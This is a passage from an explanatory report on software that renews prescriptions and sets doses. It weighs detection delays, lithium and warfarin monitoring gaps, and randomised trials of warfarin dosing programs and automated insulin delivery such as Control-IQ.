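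Mania is the worst case for a depression score like the PHQ-9. An antidepressant can trigger a manic episode in a person with undiagnosed bipolar disorder. In the first days of mania, many people feel wonderful and report energy, confidence and no low mood, so their score may well fall. A dosing rule based on that score would continue the drug as if it were working, when a doctor who recognised the mania would usually stop it. A patient's wife who sees him sleeping three hours a night and spending recklessly is likely to notice the problem before anyone who sees only the score.

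## Why a fixed renewal interval misses rapid change

A patient's need for warfarin, insulin or lithium can change within days, but a Doctronic renewal can last 90 days, as the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) noted in an April letter to the state's AI office. A short calculation, based on assumptions rather than patient data, illustrates how long a change can go unnoticed between renewals.

### The average delay

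Suppose someone checks a patient every T days, and the right dose changes on a random day between two checks. On average, the next check is half an interval away, or T/2 days. If every check catches the change, that is the whole delay. If a check catches it only with probability s, some changes survive the first check, and each failure adds another T days. The average number of failures before a success is 1/s − 1, so:

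mean delay = T/2 + T(1/s − 1) = T(1/s − 1/2)

With a perfect check every 90 days, the mean delay in detecting a change is 45 days. If each check misses three changes in ten (s = 0.7), the delay rises to about 84 days. Weekly checks with the same miss rate reduce it to 6.5 days.

| Days between checks | Every change caught (s = 1) | Seven in ten caught (s = 0.7) | Three in ten caught (s = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
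| 7 | 3.5 days | 6.5 days | 20 days |
| 30 | 15 days | 28 days | 85 days |
| 60 | 30 days | 56 days | 170 days |
| 90 | 45 days | 84 days | 255 days |

On average, a monthly check that catches three changes in ten finds them no sooner than a quarterly check that catches seven in ten, so shorter supplies help only if the checks stay as good. Some delays are also much longer than the average. With a 90-day interval, a change that happens the day after a renewal goes unchecked for 89 days, and if the first check misses it, the next is another 90 days away.

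The formula assumes that each check has an independent chance of catching what the last one missed, but real checks often miss the same problem repeatedly. A patient who cannot feel a rise in creatinine cannot report it, so an interview alone might miss it at every renewal. In other respects the formula is too pessimistic, because patients call a doctor when they feel ill, and doctors see them for other reasons between renewals.

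### A lithium level that doubles

Consider a patient whose lithium level is steady at 0.8 mmol/L, with a half-life of 24 hours. A stomach infection then halves the clearance, because dehydrated kidneys retain lithium along with salt. The patient keeps taking the same dose. The average level now heads for 1.6, and the half-life doubles to 48 hours. The gap between the current level and the eventual one starts at 0.8 and halves every two days:

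level after t days = 1.6 − 0.8 × (1/2)^(t/2)

| Days since clearance halved | Lithium level (mmol/L) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 1.40 |
| 6 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 1.55 |

Signs of poisoning are common at lithium levels above 1.5, which this patient passes on day 6. Doctors should act before then. *Can we check serum lithium levels less often without compromising patient safety?* (Heald, Holland and colleagues, 2021) cites guidance that treats levels above 1.4 as potentially toxic and calls for daily measurements.

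With checks every 90 days, the chance that one falls within those first six days is 6/90, or about 7%. It is 20% with monthly checks and 86% with weekly ones. If each check catches only 70% of changes, the chances of detection drop to 5%, 14% and 60%, so even weekly checks would miss 40% of such patients before the level reached 1.5. Few patients would stay at 1.6 for the average 84 days before detection, because they would become ill and a relative or an ambulance crew would probably find out before the renewal software detected the change.

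The result depends on the assumptions. The level takes six times the original half-life to reach 1.5, which is four and a half days for a patient with a half-life of 18 hours and nine days for one with a half-life of 36 hours. If clearance fell by a third instead of a half, the level would plateau at 1.2. If clearance halved but the kidneys recovered after three days, the level would peak at about 1.3. The starting level also matters, since the same infection would take a patient from 0.6 towards 1.2, or from 1.0 towards 2.0.

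Doctronic's pilot does not renew lithium, the most extreme example of this problem. Its formulary of about 190 drugs excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's memorandum of May 2026. But the formulary does include apixaban and rivaroxaban, whose correct doses depend on kidney function.

### What a check can see

The value of s depends on what information the software has and what has changed. A renewal service might use a fill record, a full health record and the patient's answers, and each misses different changes.

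| Change since the last renewal | Fill record | Full health record | Patient's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prescription for an interacting drug | Usually | Usually | If the patient mentions it |
| Ibuprofen from a supermarket | No | Rarely | If asked |
| Rise in creatinine | No | Only if someone ordered a test | No |
| Diarrhoea this week | No | Only if the patient sought care | If asked |
| Dose changed over the phone | No | Usually, in the notes | Usually |
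| New diagnosis of bipolar disorder | At most a hint, from new drugs | Usually | If the patient chooses to tell |
| Allergic reaction after one tablet | Only a missing refill | Usually | Usually |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy calls the health record "a clinical narrative" and contrasts it with the fill record. Its examples include a new bipolar diagnosis in someone who takes an antidepressant and a recent pregnancy in someone whose drug could harm the fetus. The fill record could look regular in both cases.

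However, a full health record would not necessarily help the lithium patient. On day 6, the latest lithium level in it might be the 0.8 from two months earlier, which would look reassuring. A health record holds the results of tests already ordered, so it is better at revealing a decline in kidney function over a year than one in the past few days. The patient's answer about diarrhoea might be the only up-to-date information available. That answer is useful only if the software treats it as a reason to get a new test, and the doctor can then compare the result with the old record.

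Fill records can be out of date too. *Measurement of Completeness and Timeliness of Linked Electronic Health Record Pharmacy Data* followed 1,244 patients whose doctors had prescribed hormone tablets for breast cancer. For 23% of them, the pharmacy data linked to the health record did not refresh within 90 days of the prescription. A service that requests the fill record again at each renewal may get more current data, but the data will not show whether the patient took the tablets.

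The Office accepts that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the Doctronic pilot covers. In its defence, it cites gaps between record systems, as well as the hurried clinicians and the pharmacists mentioned earlier. About 96% of American acute care hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified electronic records in 2021, but those records often do not follow a patient from one provider to another. Telehealth companies have for years renewed prescriptions for people whose earlier records they cannot see. The Office argues that requiring full records would hold the software to a standard that several conventional services do not meet.

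None of this shortens the delay for a patient whose kidneys are failing. The Office also acknowledges that precise national data on how carefully clinicians review each renewal are limited, so nobody can reliably estimate s for ordinary practice. Its comparison with pharmacists omits the difference between a temporary refill and repeated renewals. Utah lets a pharmacist cover a gap by dispensing an emergency refill, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation. A renewal service may assess the same patient every quarter for years, missing the same kinds of problems each time.

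### Overdue tests at renewal

*Pharmacist-Managed Refill Service Impacts on Clinician Workload and Medication Interventions* (Hurley-Kim, Keyvani and colleagues, 2023) describes pharmacists who handled drug renewals for a community clinic system in California. The pharmacists could see the clinic's health record and handled requests from about seven or eight patients an hour. In 1,255 encounters, they recommended overdue laboratory tests 205 times and overdue appointments 211 times. All the patients had seen a clinician within the past year.

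The pharmacists also found 83 problems with the treatment. In 17 the dose was too high and in 20 it was too low, often because the patient needed a taper, a titration or an adjustment for kidney function. One patient's creatinine had risen significantly after the patient started lisinopril, a drug Doctronic may renew. Three months later, the patients' own clinicians had still not addressed 46 of the 83 problems. The delay formula covers only the time until a problem is detected, so the time until a patient gets the right dose can be much longer.

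*Outcomes of a pharmacist-managed medication refill program* (Billups, Delate and colleagues, 2013) examined drugs that were due for a laboratory test when patients at Kaiser Permanente Colorado, a large health system, requested a renewal. Under usual care, patients completed the test within a month for 29% of those drugs. When pharmacists managed the requests and ordered the tests, patients did so for 49%, so about half the tests were still outstanding after a month even with someone responsible for them.

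Lithium patients, whose treatment depends on blood tests, often go without them as well:

- Fisher, Hopcroft and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in medication safety indicators in England throughout the covid-19 pandemic*, searched the general practice records of 56.8 million people. In the average practice, 31% of lithium patients had no recorded level in the previous three months in early 2020, and 38% a year later.
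- *Towards a Safe and Effective Lithium Therapeutic Range for Older Adults*, a review by a task force on bipolar disorder, describes 5,503 older lithium users in Ontario. Only 24% had a level on record within 90 days, 42% within 180 days and 67% within a year.

The English figures probably overstate the problem. They can miss tests done in hospitals and psychiatric clinics, and NICE allows many patients six months between tests after the first year. The Ontario figures are stronger evidence of a problem, because older people should be tested every three months and a third had no recorded level after twelve months.

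Data from British general practices show how closely testing can follow the calendar. *Examining variations in prescribing safety in UK general practice* found that 19% of patients on repeat lithium had no lithium level recorded in the three months before 1 April 2013. Between May and September the figure was 34%. The researchers traced the difference to a jump in testing every January since at least 2005. Lithium patients presumably don't become ill more often in January, so many of those tests must have had little to do with the patient's condition.

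Field (2024), in *AHRQ Grant Final Progress Report*, cites a finding that 41% of preventable, serious drug injuries outside hospital involved inadequate laboratory monitoring. Timely tests alone might not have prevented all of them, since somebody would also have had to read the results and change the dose.

### The weeks after a hospital stay

Hospital doctors often change several drugs at once, and the illness that led to admission may still be affecting the patient's kidneys or appetite after discharge. A renewal request in the weeks after discharge is therefore riskier than most. For *Medication Errors and Gaps in Medication Discharge Planning for Hospitalized Older Adults* (2025), Anderson, Wilson and colleagues telephoned 151 people aged 65 or older who had left a Boston hospital with changes to their blood-pressure or diabetes drugs. The researchers compared what each person reported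 taking with the discharge summary, allowing for later changes in the records.

After a week, 39% of patients were not taking a drug they should have been taking, were still taking one the hospital had stopped, or were taking the wrong dose. Half of those still in the study made further errors between then and day 90. Before this, 93% had said they clearly understood the purpose of each of their drugs. They made errors about as often as those who didn't say so (39% against 4 of 11 people), although the second group is too small for a firm comparison.

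An interview at renewal relies on the same kind of self-report. The patients failed to correctly identify 14% of the changes the hospital had made, so a renewal service that relied on their answers could easily restart a tablet that the hospital had stopped. By day 90, clinicians or patients had altered a third of the discharge changes again, so a 90-day renewal issued in the week after discharge could well still be running after the treatment plan has changed.

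The study counted errors rather than injuries, and only 28% of the eligible patients agreed to take part. It also left out people with serious memory problems, and people with milder problems who had no caregiver to help, so the true error rate may be higher. For anticoagulants, *Coordination of Oral Anticoagulant Care at Hospital Discharge (COACHeD)*, the plan for a Canadian trial, cites its researchers' earlier finding that the risk of adverse events is high soon after discharge. It also notes a lack of good evidence on which discharge arrangements reduce that risk.

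*Drug–Drug Interactions with Oral Anticoagulants as Potentially Inappropriate Medications* illustrates how hard these cases can be to interpret. Of 3,867 older patients who took an oral anticoagulant before admission, 1,988 did not continue it in hospital. Among those, 302 had a bleed and 653 came in for surgery. The other 1,033 may have had a short stay without a hospital prescription, switched to injected heparin, or lost the drug through an oversight. A fill record could show the same gap whether doctors stopped the anticoagulant because of a bleed or forgot to restart it. Renewing the drug could be dangerous after a bleed, but so could refusing to renew it when doctors had only forgotten to restart it.

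### Stable patients can often wait longer

The delay formula gives the delay for each change but not how often changes happen. Suppose a service looks after 1,000 patients, and 2% of them have a serious change in a year. If each check has a 70% chance of detecting a change, moving from quarterly to weekly checks would reveal each change 77 days sooner on average. It would also require about 48,000 extra checks a year, or 31 for every patient-day of delay avoided. Most of those checks would find nothing, but each would take up the patient's time and often require a blood sample.

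Schulman, Parpia and colleagues (2011) tested a longer interval for warfarin in *Warfarin dose assessment every 4 weeks versus every 12 weeks*. They randomised 250 patients in Hamilton, Ontario, whose dose had not changed for at least six months, to have it reassessed every 4 weeks or every 12 weeks. Over a year, patients spent 74.1% of the time in the therapeutic range with 4-week assessments and 71.6% with 12-week assessments. The true difference could have been as large as 7.3 percentage points, just under the 7.5 that the researchers had set as acceptable. Bleeding, clots and deaths did not differ between the groups, but a trial of this size was unlikely to detect a difference in such rare events.

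The 12-week patients still had a blood test every 4 weeks. For two tests out of three, the laboratory sent the clinic an invented result within the target range, so nobody adjusted the dose. According to NEJM Clinician, the laboratory still reported the real INR if it was below 1.5 or above 4.5. Someone with a 90-day renewal and no blood test would lack that protection. The trial supports adjusting a stable patient's dose less often, but it doesn't show that monitoring is unnecessary. Its researchers called for a trial of less frequent testing before clinics adopted it routinely.

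Some sources support spacing out the tests themselves. *The Hospitalist's What is the interval for monitoring warfarin therapy* cites one randomised trial in favour of six-week intervals for reliable patients who understand how diet, illness and other drugs affect warfarin. The American College of Chest Physicians' 2012 guideline allows up to 12 weeks, according to *The experience of Hamad General Hospital collaborative anticoagulation clinic in Qatar*. In a scheme the clinic describes, a patient with one INR in range returns within a week, a patient with two returns after two weeks, and the interval can grow to 12 weeks if the results stay good. The longer interval therefore depends on the patient's test results, whereas a 90-day prescription often reflects only how many tablets an insurer will pay for at a time.

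The best case for longer intervals with lithium comes from Heald and colleagues, who analysed 46,555 tests from 3,371 people at three British centres. When one result was between 0.40 and 0.99 mmol/L, the next was also in that range 90% of the time after three months and 85% after six. Among patients who had stayed between 0.40 and 0.79 for the previous year, 90% were still on target after six months. Heald and colleagues proposed testing this group every six months, regardless of age. They proposed keeping the three-month interval for people between 0.80 and 0.99, because 10% of their next results were 1.0 or higher, compared with 2% for people who started lower.

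These figures show that lithium levels seldom drift far in stable patients, but they are less informative about rapid change. Someone who becomes dehydrated in the fourth week and recovers by the eighth can have two normal results three months apart and a dangerous level in between. The data included tests from hospital wards and emergency departments, so some poisonings would appear in them, but not those of patients who felt sick for a few days and stayed at home.

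### Correcting the dose too soon

Frequent checks can cause harm, as in the earlier warfarin example, if software reacts before the last dose change has taken effect. Suppose the lithium patient could have a blood test every morning, and a simple rule multiplied the current dose by 0.8 and divided it by the latest level. The patient's clearance has halved, so the correct dose is half the original. On the first day the level is 1.03, so the rule cuts the dose to 77% of the original, and on the second day it cuts the dose to 57%. The level is still above 0.8 because the earlier cuts have barely begun to work, so the rule keeps cutting, and by day 5 the dose is 35% of the original. The level then falls to about 0.70 before the rule raises the dose to more than half the original.

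That dip is mild, but the timing could make it serious. If the kidneys recovered on day 5 and the dose stayed at 35%, the level would settle near 0.28, which is too low to protect most patients from relapse. A rule that waited until day 10 would have cut the dose to 51%, which is almost exactly right, but the patient would have spent several days above 1.4. A rule that accounted for the doses already taken would need a good estimate of the half-life, which had also changed.

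The warfarin trial offers a little evidence that clinicians make unnecessary adjustments. At least one dose change was made for 56% of patients assessed every 4 weeks, against 37% of those assessed every 12 weeks, yet time in range was only 2.5 percentage points higher in the 4-week group. Some of the extra changes were probably responses to ordinary variation in the INR. The trial doesn't prove overcorrection, because the patients assessed more often still did slightly better.

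### When the supply runs out

A renewal service could avoid approving a wrong dose by refusing every patient with an overdue test, but interrupting an anticoagulant can cause a stroke. The US labels of apixaban and rivaroxaban carry a boxed warning that stopping either drug early raises the risk of clots. They advise doctors to consider another anticoagulant unless the patient is stopping because of dangerous bleeding or has completed the course. The rivaroxaban label cites trials in which patients with atrial fibrillation had more strokes while switching from rivaroxaban to warfarin. Both drugs wear off quickly, so a missed dose can start to cause harm as soon as a wrong dose can.

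Suppose a patient with atrial fibrillation has three days of apixaban left and requests more, but the software withholds it until a kidney test is on file. If the result takes ten days, the patient goes a week without the drug. If the patient's stroke risk is 5% a year without treatment and the drug prevents two-thirds of strokes, the gap adds about 0.06 percentage points to that risk, or one stroke for roughly every 1,600 such gaps. This is a small risk for one person, but it matters in a service with hundreds of thousands of patients. The estimate excludes any extra tendency to clot just after stopping the drug.

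Whether the software should refuse a renewal depends on the drug and the reason for concern. For a patient on apixaban whose kidney tests have been steady for years, a result that is two weeks late seems a poor reason to stop the tablets. After a week of vomiting, the same patient needs a test quickly but probably still needs the anticoagulant in the meantime. With lithium, vomiting or diarrhoea can make the next few doses more dangerous than a short gap in treatment, although stopping for longer raises the risk of a manic relapse.

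Doctors who renew prescriptions already face this choice. In *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care*, Finnish physicians described getting requests for patients they had never met and drugs they rarely prescribed, with too little time to check the monitoring. They had to decide whether it was riskier to renew without the necessary tests or to leave the patient without the drug. They sometimes declined when they did not know how to monitor the drug and could find no treatment plan. In Utah, a patient who is refused a renewal may still get tablets, because a pharmacist who has the drug on file can dispense an emergency refill. But the pharmacist may not have a more recent kidney test than the software had.

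## Randomised trials of dosing algorithms

Researchers have run randomised trials of dosing software since the 1990s, first for warfarin and later for insulin. In most of them the software controlled the INR or glucose at least as well as the alternative. But the insulin trials enrolled carefully selected patients, and most ended within six months.

### Adjusting the weekly dose of warfarin

The simplest warfarin rule takes the latest INR and changes the total weekly dose by a set percentage. Suppose a patient with a target of 2 to 3 takes 5 mg a day, or 35 mg a week, and has an INR of 3.6. The rule calls for a 10% cut:

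new weekly dose = 35 × (1 − 0.10) = 31.5 mg

A patient with 5 mg tablets can't take exactly 31.5 mg a week, because half-tablets change the total in steps of 2.5 mg. The clinic chooses between 32.5 mg, a cut of 7%, and 30 mg, a cut of 14%. It repeats the test a week or two later, when most of the change has taken effect.

RE-LY, a large trial that compared warfarin with the newer anticoagulant dabigatran, gave its clinics this set of adjustments for warfarin:

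| INR | Change to the weekly dose |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or below | Increase by 15% |
| 1.51 to 1.99 | Increase by 10% |
| 2 to 3 | None |
| 3.01 to 4 | Reduce by 10% |
| 4.01 to 4.99 | Skip one day, then reduce by 10% |
| 5 to 8.99 | Stop until the INR is back in range, then reduce by 15% |

Clinics did not always follow the table. A later analysis of about 6,000 of the trial's warfarin patients found that time in therapeutic range was roughly 6 percentage points higher for every 10-point rise in the share of a clinic's doses that matched the table. Nobody randomised the clinics to follow the table, so better-run clinics doing everything more carefully may explain part of the difference.

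The rule uses only the current dose and the latest INR. If an antibiotic caused the INR of 3.6, the rule will restore the old dose only after a later test comes back low. The rule can also overreact to ordinary variation. The American College of Chest Physicians' 2012 guideline suggests keeping the dose unchanged after a single result up to 0.5 outside the range in a previously stable patient, so an INR of 3.6 would lead to a cut but 3.4 would not.

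More complex programs also use the patient's earlier doses and results. CoaguTel, a Danish program described in *Effects of computer-assisted oral anticoagulant therapy*, received each INR directly from the laboratory and suggested a warfarin dose and a date for the next test. The date matters as much as the dose because it determines how long a wrong dose can continue before a test reveals it.

### Warfarin programs against experienced staff

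The best-known early trial took place at five European centres and included 285 patients. According to *Computers beat out staff*, a news report on the trial, patients spent 63% of treatment days in the target INR range when a program set the dose, compared with 53% when experienced staff did. In the first few weeks, staff distrusted the program, so they checked its doses and made many of the decisions themselves, but they later stopped intervening. These overrides probably made the two groups more alike, so the program's real advantage may have been a little larger.

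In 2008, Poller, Keown and colleagues published a much larger trial, *An international multicenter randomized study of computer-assisted oral anticoagulant dosage*. It compared dosing by two commercial programs, PARMA 5 and DAWN AC, with dosing by medical staff at 32 centres in 13 countries. The trial randomised 13,219 patients and followed them for 18,617 patient-years. Patients dosed by the programs spent significantly more time in range at most centres, although in a trial this large even a small improvement can be statistically significant.

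The programs' effect on clinical events, such as bleeds and clots, is less certain. There were fewer events with computer-assisted dosing, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (P = 0.1). Among the 3,209 patients taking warfarin for a clot in the leg or lung, there were 37 fewer events, a reduction of 24%, which implies about 154 events with staff dosing and 117 with the programs. If the groups were equal in size, a simple calculation from these counts suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one in 40 trials. Poller and colleagues' analysis put it at one in 1,000. With either estimate, the result needs confirmation because it comes from one subgroup of a trial with no clear overall difference.

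*A multicentre randomised clinical endpoint study of parma 5* reports on 10,421 patients at 19 centres. These appear to be largely the same patients, so the paper should not count as separate confirmation.

Poller and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that software can set warfarin doses safely, but their centres all had an established interest in anticoagulation and tested the software as an aid to staff. Software that sends doses directly to patients of a busy general practice could do worse, particularly if nobody asks about antibiotics or missed tablets. Poller and colleagues warned that other programs on the market still needed their own tests of safety and reliability.

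### Genotype-guided warfarin: COAG and EU-PACT

The percentage rule adjusts an existing dose, so it cannot set a new patient's first dose. Researchers have built formulas that predict a starting dose from age, body size and other medicines. Some also include the patient's variants of the genes for CYP2C9, the enzyme that breaks down warfarin, and VKORC1, the protein that warfarin blocks. Two trials published in 2013 tested whether adding this genetic information helped, and reached opposite results.

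| | COAG | EU-PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,015 in the United States | 455 in Britain and Sweden |
| Comparison | A formula using clinical details only | A fixed schedule for the first three days |
| Period measured | First 4 weeks | First 12 weeks |
| Time in range, with genes | 45.2% | 67.4% |
| Time in range, without genes | 45.4% | 60.3% |

Differences between the comparison groups probably explain much of the disagreement. In COAG, both groups started on a dose tailored to the patient, so the trial measured only the added effect of using genetic information. In EU-PACT, the comparison group started on standard doses that were too high for some people and too low for others. The EU-PACT result could therefore be partly due to tailoring the dose to the patient, with or without genetic information.

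Ancestry also mattered. About 27% of COAG's patients were Black, while nearly all of EU-PACT's were white. Black patients in COAG spent 35.2% of the time in range with the genetic formula and 43.5% without it. The formula included the CYP2C9 variants most common in people of European descent but omitted others more common in people of African descent. It calculated doses as if the omitted variants were absent, so a patient who carried one could receive too high a dose. The trial's overall average would have hidden this harm, so any learned dosing model needs separate results for the groups that its training data covered poorly.

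EU-PACT genotyped patients with a rapid bedside test before the first dose. In COAG, the genotype was available that early for only 45% of patients. COAG also hid the dose from patients and clinicians for four weeks, which made the formula hard to override. EU-PACT was not blinded, and its clinicians returned to their usual dosing practice after the first days.

The trials excluded people already settled on warfarin and were too small to compare rates of serious bleeding. A third trial, GIFT, gave genetic dosing some support in 2017. It enrolled 1,650 older patients having a hip or knee replaced and, like COAG, compared the genetic formula with a clinical one. A combined outcome of major bleeding, clots, death or an INR of 4 or more occurred in 10.8% of patients given genetic dosing and 14.7% of those given clinical dosing. Much of the difference came from high INRs rather than from bleeding,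 clots or death, and about nine in ten of the patients were white.

### How an insulin pump predicts glucose

Unlike a warfarin program, which responds to the last result, an insulin controller has to anticipate changes in glucose. Control-IQ, software that runs on Tandem Diabetes Care's pumps, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. It uses the sensor's readings, the insulin it has already delivered and what the wearer has entered about meals, exercise and sleep, according to Innolitics' *DEN190034 · Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc* (2019), a copy of the FDA's decision memorandum.

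Suppose the sensor reads 200 mg/dL and glucose has been rising by 3 mg/dL every five minutes. If that rise continues, glucose will be 218 in half an hour. But the wearer took 2 units of rapid-acting insulin 15 minutes ago, and almost none of it has acted yet. If a quarter of it acts in the next half-hour, and each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, the prediction falls by 20, to 198.

The prediction determines what the pump does next. diaTribe, a diabetes news site, gives these thresholds:

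| Glucose predicted in 30 minutes | Action |
|---|---|
| Above 180 mg/dL | Give a correction dose, at most once an hour |
| Above 160 mg/dL | Increase background insulin |
| 112.5 to 160 mg/dL | Keep the wearer's usual settings |
| Below 112.5 mg/dL | Reduce background insulin |
| Below 70 mg/dL | Stop background insulin |

A correction aims for 110 mg/dL but supplies only about 60% of the calculated dose. The calculation also allows for insulin that is still acting, as Cambridge University Hospitals' *Tandem t:slim X2 Control-IQ supplement* explains. In simplified form:

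correction = 0.6 × ((predicted glucose − 110) ÷ fall per unit − units still acting)

In the example, the full correction is (198 − 110) ÷ 40, or 2.2 units. Since 2 units are still acting, only 0.2 more are needed, and the controller gives 60% of that, about 0.1 units. A controller that ignored the earlier dose would predict a glucose of 218 mg/dL and give 1.6 units on top of the 2 already in the body. The extra insulin would eventually lower glucose by another 65 mg/dL and could cause a serious low. Engineers call this mistake insulin stacking, and it is a faster version of the one in the earlier warfarin example.

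Control-IQ is only partly autonomous because the wearer still gives insulin for meals and can change the background rate or give extra insulin while the software is running. This type of system is often called a hybrid closed loop.

### The main trial in type 1 diabetes

Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) tested Control-IQ, an automated system, in 168 people with type 1 diabetes at seven American university centres. They randomly assigned 112 people to Control-IQ and 56 to a pump and glucose sensor without automatic adjustment. Everyone completed the 26-week trial.

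Time in glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day. People using Control-IQ also spent 13 minutes less each day below 70 mg/dL, whereas the usual danger when a doctor or patient simply increases insulin is more episodes of low glucose.

The same sensor guided the pump and supplied the trial's main result, so a sensor that read too low or too high would have distorted both. HbA1c, which a central laboratory measured from blood samples, provides an independent check. It was 0.33 percentage points lower with Control-IQ than in the comparison group. The improvement was modest, but participants started at an average of 7.4%, close to the usual target of 7%.

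Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, which the trial defined as a low that left someone too impaired to treat it without help. One person using Control-IQ developed ketoacidosis after the tubing that carries insulin into the body failed. There were also 13 less serious episodes of high glucose or ketones (the acids that build up when insulin runs short) in the Control-IQ group and two in the comparison group. Brown and colleagues suspected that this gap came from stricter reporting rules for the experimental pump. Home ketone tests support them, since raised levels occurred on 14 days in the larger Control-IQ group and 15 in the comparison group. (A software fault also interrupted automated use for 33 people, but it caused no serious harm.)

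The participants were a favourable group for testing a new device. They had all used insulin for at least a year, 79% already used a pump, and more than 80% had a university degree. Only seven of the 168 had an HbA1c of 9% or more. The trial also excluded people who took glucose-lowering drugs other than insulin and metformin.

Other trials of automated insulin delivery in type 1 diabetes have found similar improvements in glucose. *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes* (Tauschmann, Thabit and colleagues, 2018) reports a 12-week trial of a different algorithm in 86 people. Time in range was 10.8 percentage points higher with automation. There was again no severe hypoglycaemia, but failed tubing caused one case of ketoacidosis. Brown and colleagues cite another 12-week trial in which people using a closed loop had five episodes of severe hypoglycaemia. *Daytime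 and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven randomised trials of Control-IQ and found a gain of 11.75 percentage points in time in range. Daytime lows did not fall significantly, plausibly because wearers eat, exercise and give their own meal doses during the day.

### The 2025 trial in type 2 diabetes

Many more people have type 2 diabetes than type 1, and they are often older and take more drugs. In *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*, Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 319 adults to use a newer version of Control-IQ or continue their existing insulin treatment. Both groups wore glucose sensors. *Automated Insulin Delivery Effectively Lowers HbA1c in Type 2 Diabetes* (Iapoce, 2025) reports that 98% of each group completed the 13-week trial.

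| | Type 1, Control-IQ | Type 1, comparison | Type 2, Control-IQ+ | Type 2, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in glucose range, before | 61% | 59% | 48% | 51% |
| Time in glucose range, in trial | 71% | 59% | 64% | 52% |
| HbA1c, before | 7.4% | 7.4% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| HbA1c, at end | 7.1% | 7.4% | 7.3% | 7.7% |

The adjusted difference in HbA1c was 0.6 percentage points, nearly twice that in the type 1 trial. People who started at 9% or above improved the most, from an average of 10.3% to 7.9%. They had more room for improvement than most, and HbA1c also fell in the equivalent patients in the comparison group, from 9.7% to 8.6%. Average insulin use dropped by 8 units a day with automation, so the software did not lower HbA1c by giving everybody more insulin. One person in the automated group had severe hypoglycaemia and recovered after eating carbohydrate.

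Both groups in the type 1 trial had a pump and a sensor, so the trial isolated the effect of automation. In the type 2 trial, 96% of participants had been injecting insulin, three-quarters had been taking fixed mealtime doses, and the comparison group continued its usual treatment. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the pump, the training or better mealtime dosing rather than the algorithm. Jendle, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, made the same kind of comparison in type 1 diabetes. It tests whether people who inject would do better with the whole system, but provides less evidence about the quality of the dosing rule.

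Tandem Diabetes Care's *A Randomized Trial Evaluating Control-IQ+ Technology in Adults With Type 2 Diabetes* left out many of the patients whose insulin needs were likely to change quickly. According to its registry entry, the trial excluded anyone who was taking steroid tablets or expected to need them. Participants also had to have had a stable insulin routine and stable doses of other diabetes drugs for the previous three months. Investigators could turn away people if a kidney, liver, heart or psychiatric condition, or another medicine they took, raised a safety concern.

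Tandem ran the trial, and both patients and doctors knew who was receiving which treatment. Blinding would have been almost impossible with a pump, and this knowledge could do little to bias the measurement of a laboratory result such as HbA1c. However, 71% of participants had used a glucose sensor before, which may be unusually high for people with type 2 diabetes on insulin, according to U.S. Medicine's *Study Finds Beneficial AID Use Beyond Type 1 Diabetes*. A commentary summarised in ACP's *In insulin-treated T2D, automated insulin delivery reduced HbA1c without increasing hypoglycemic events* (2025) cautioned that users would need to be attentive and able to solve problems with the device.

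A few smaller trials have included sicker patients or removed the need to announce meals. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, a 2026 review, describes one in which 26 people on dialysis spent 20 days on a fully automated system and 20 on their usual insulin. Time in range was 52.8% on the automated system and 37.7% on usual insulin, and time below 70 mg/dL was very low in both periods. One person had severe hypoglycaemia during the automated period, while the algorithm was not running. These results are encouraging for people with kidney failure, though 20 days is too short to cover many illnesses or changes in treatment.

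Ali, Bilal and colleagues (*Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, 2026) pooled ten randomised trials with 786 people and found an average gain of 22 percentage points in time in range. The gain was only 14 points in Kudva and colleagues' trial, by far the largest in this field, so the pooled figure is probably too high for ordinary outpatients. Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues (*Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery*, 2026) noted that studies in type 2 diabetes are few and often small.

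### How large a trial must be to find rare harm

A trial with no severe hypoglycaemia can still be compatible with a fairly high risk. If severe lows occur independently at an average rate of r per person-year, the chance of seeing none in N person-years is:

chance of no events = e^(−rN)

This chance falls to 5% when rN is about 3, so the highest rate reasonably compatible with no events is about 3 ÷ N. People using Control-IQ in the type 1 trial contributed about 56 person-years, so their true rate of severe lows could have been as high as 3 ÷ 56, or about 5 per 100 people a year. In the type 2 trial, one event in about 54 person-years is compatible with a rate of up to about 9 per 100 people a year.

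Comparing two treatments takes many more people. Suppose severe lows affect 2 in every 100 people a year with ordinary treatment, and a faulty algorithm doubles that to 4. A trial would need about 1,200 person-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

| Trial | People with software doses | Approximate person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Poller and colleagues, warfarin | 6,716 | 9,400 |
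| Brown and colleagues, type 1 diabetes | 112 | 56 |
| Kudva and colleagues, type 2 diabetes | 215 | 54 |
| Weekly insulin app (d-Nav) | 93 | 46 |
| Voice assistant for insulin | 16 | 2.5 |

Only the warfarin trial comes close to the necessary size. Brown and colleagues needed 123 people to detect an improvement in time in range and increased the number to 168 to assess safety better. The FDA still concluded that the trial was "not adequately powered" to compare rates of ketoacidosis and severe hypoglycaemia, and was concerned that participants were better educated than most people who would use the device.

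The agency authorised Control-IQ anyway and ordered a study following at least 1,354 users for a year. *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology* (Graham, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) reports lower rates of both harms than in historical data. The study had no randomised comparison group, and people who start on a new pump may differ from those in the older data, so it cannot easily show how much of the improvement the algorithm caused. It can still rule out a high rate of harm in new users.

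### Insulin apps that adjust the dose daily or weekly

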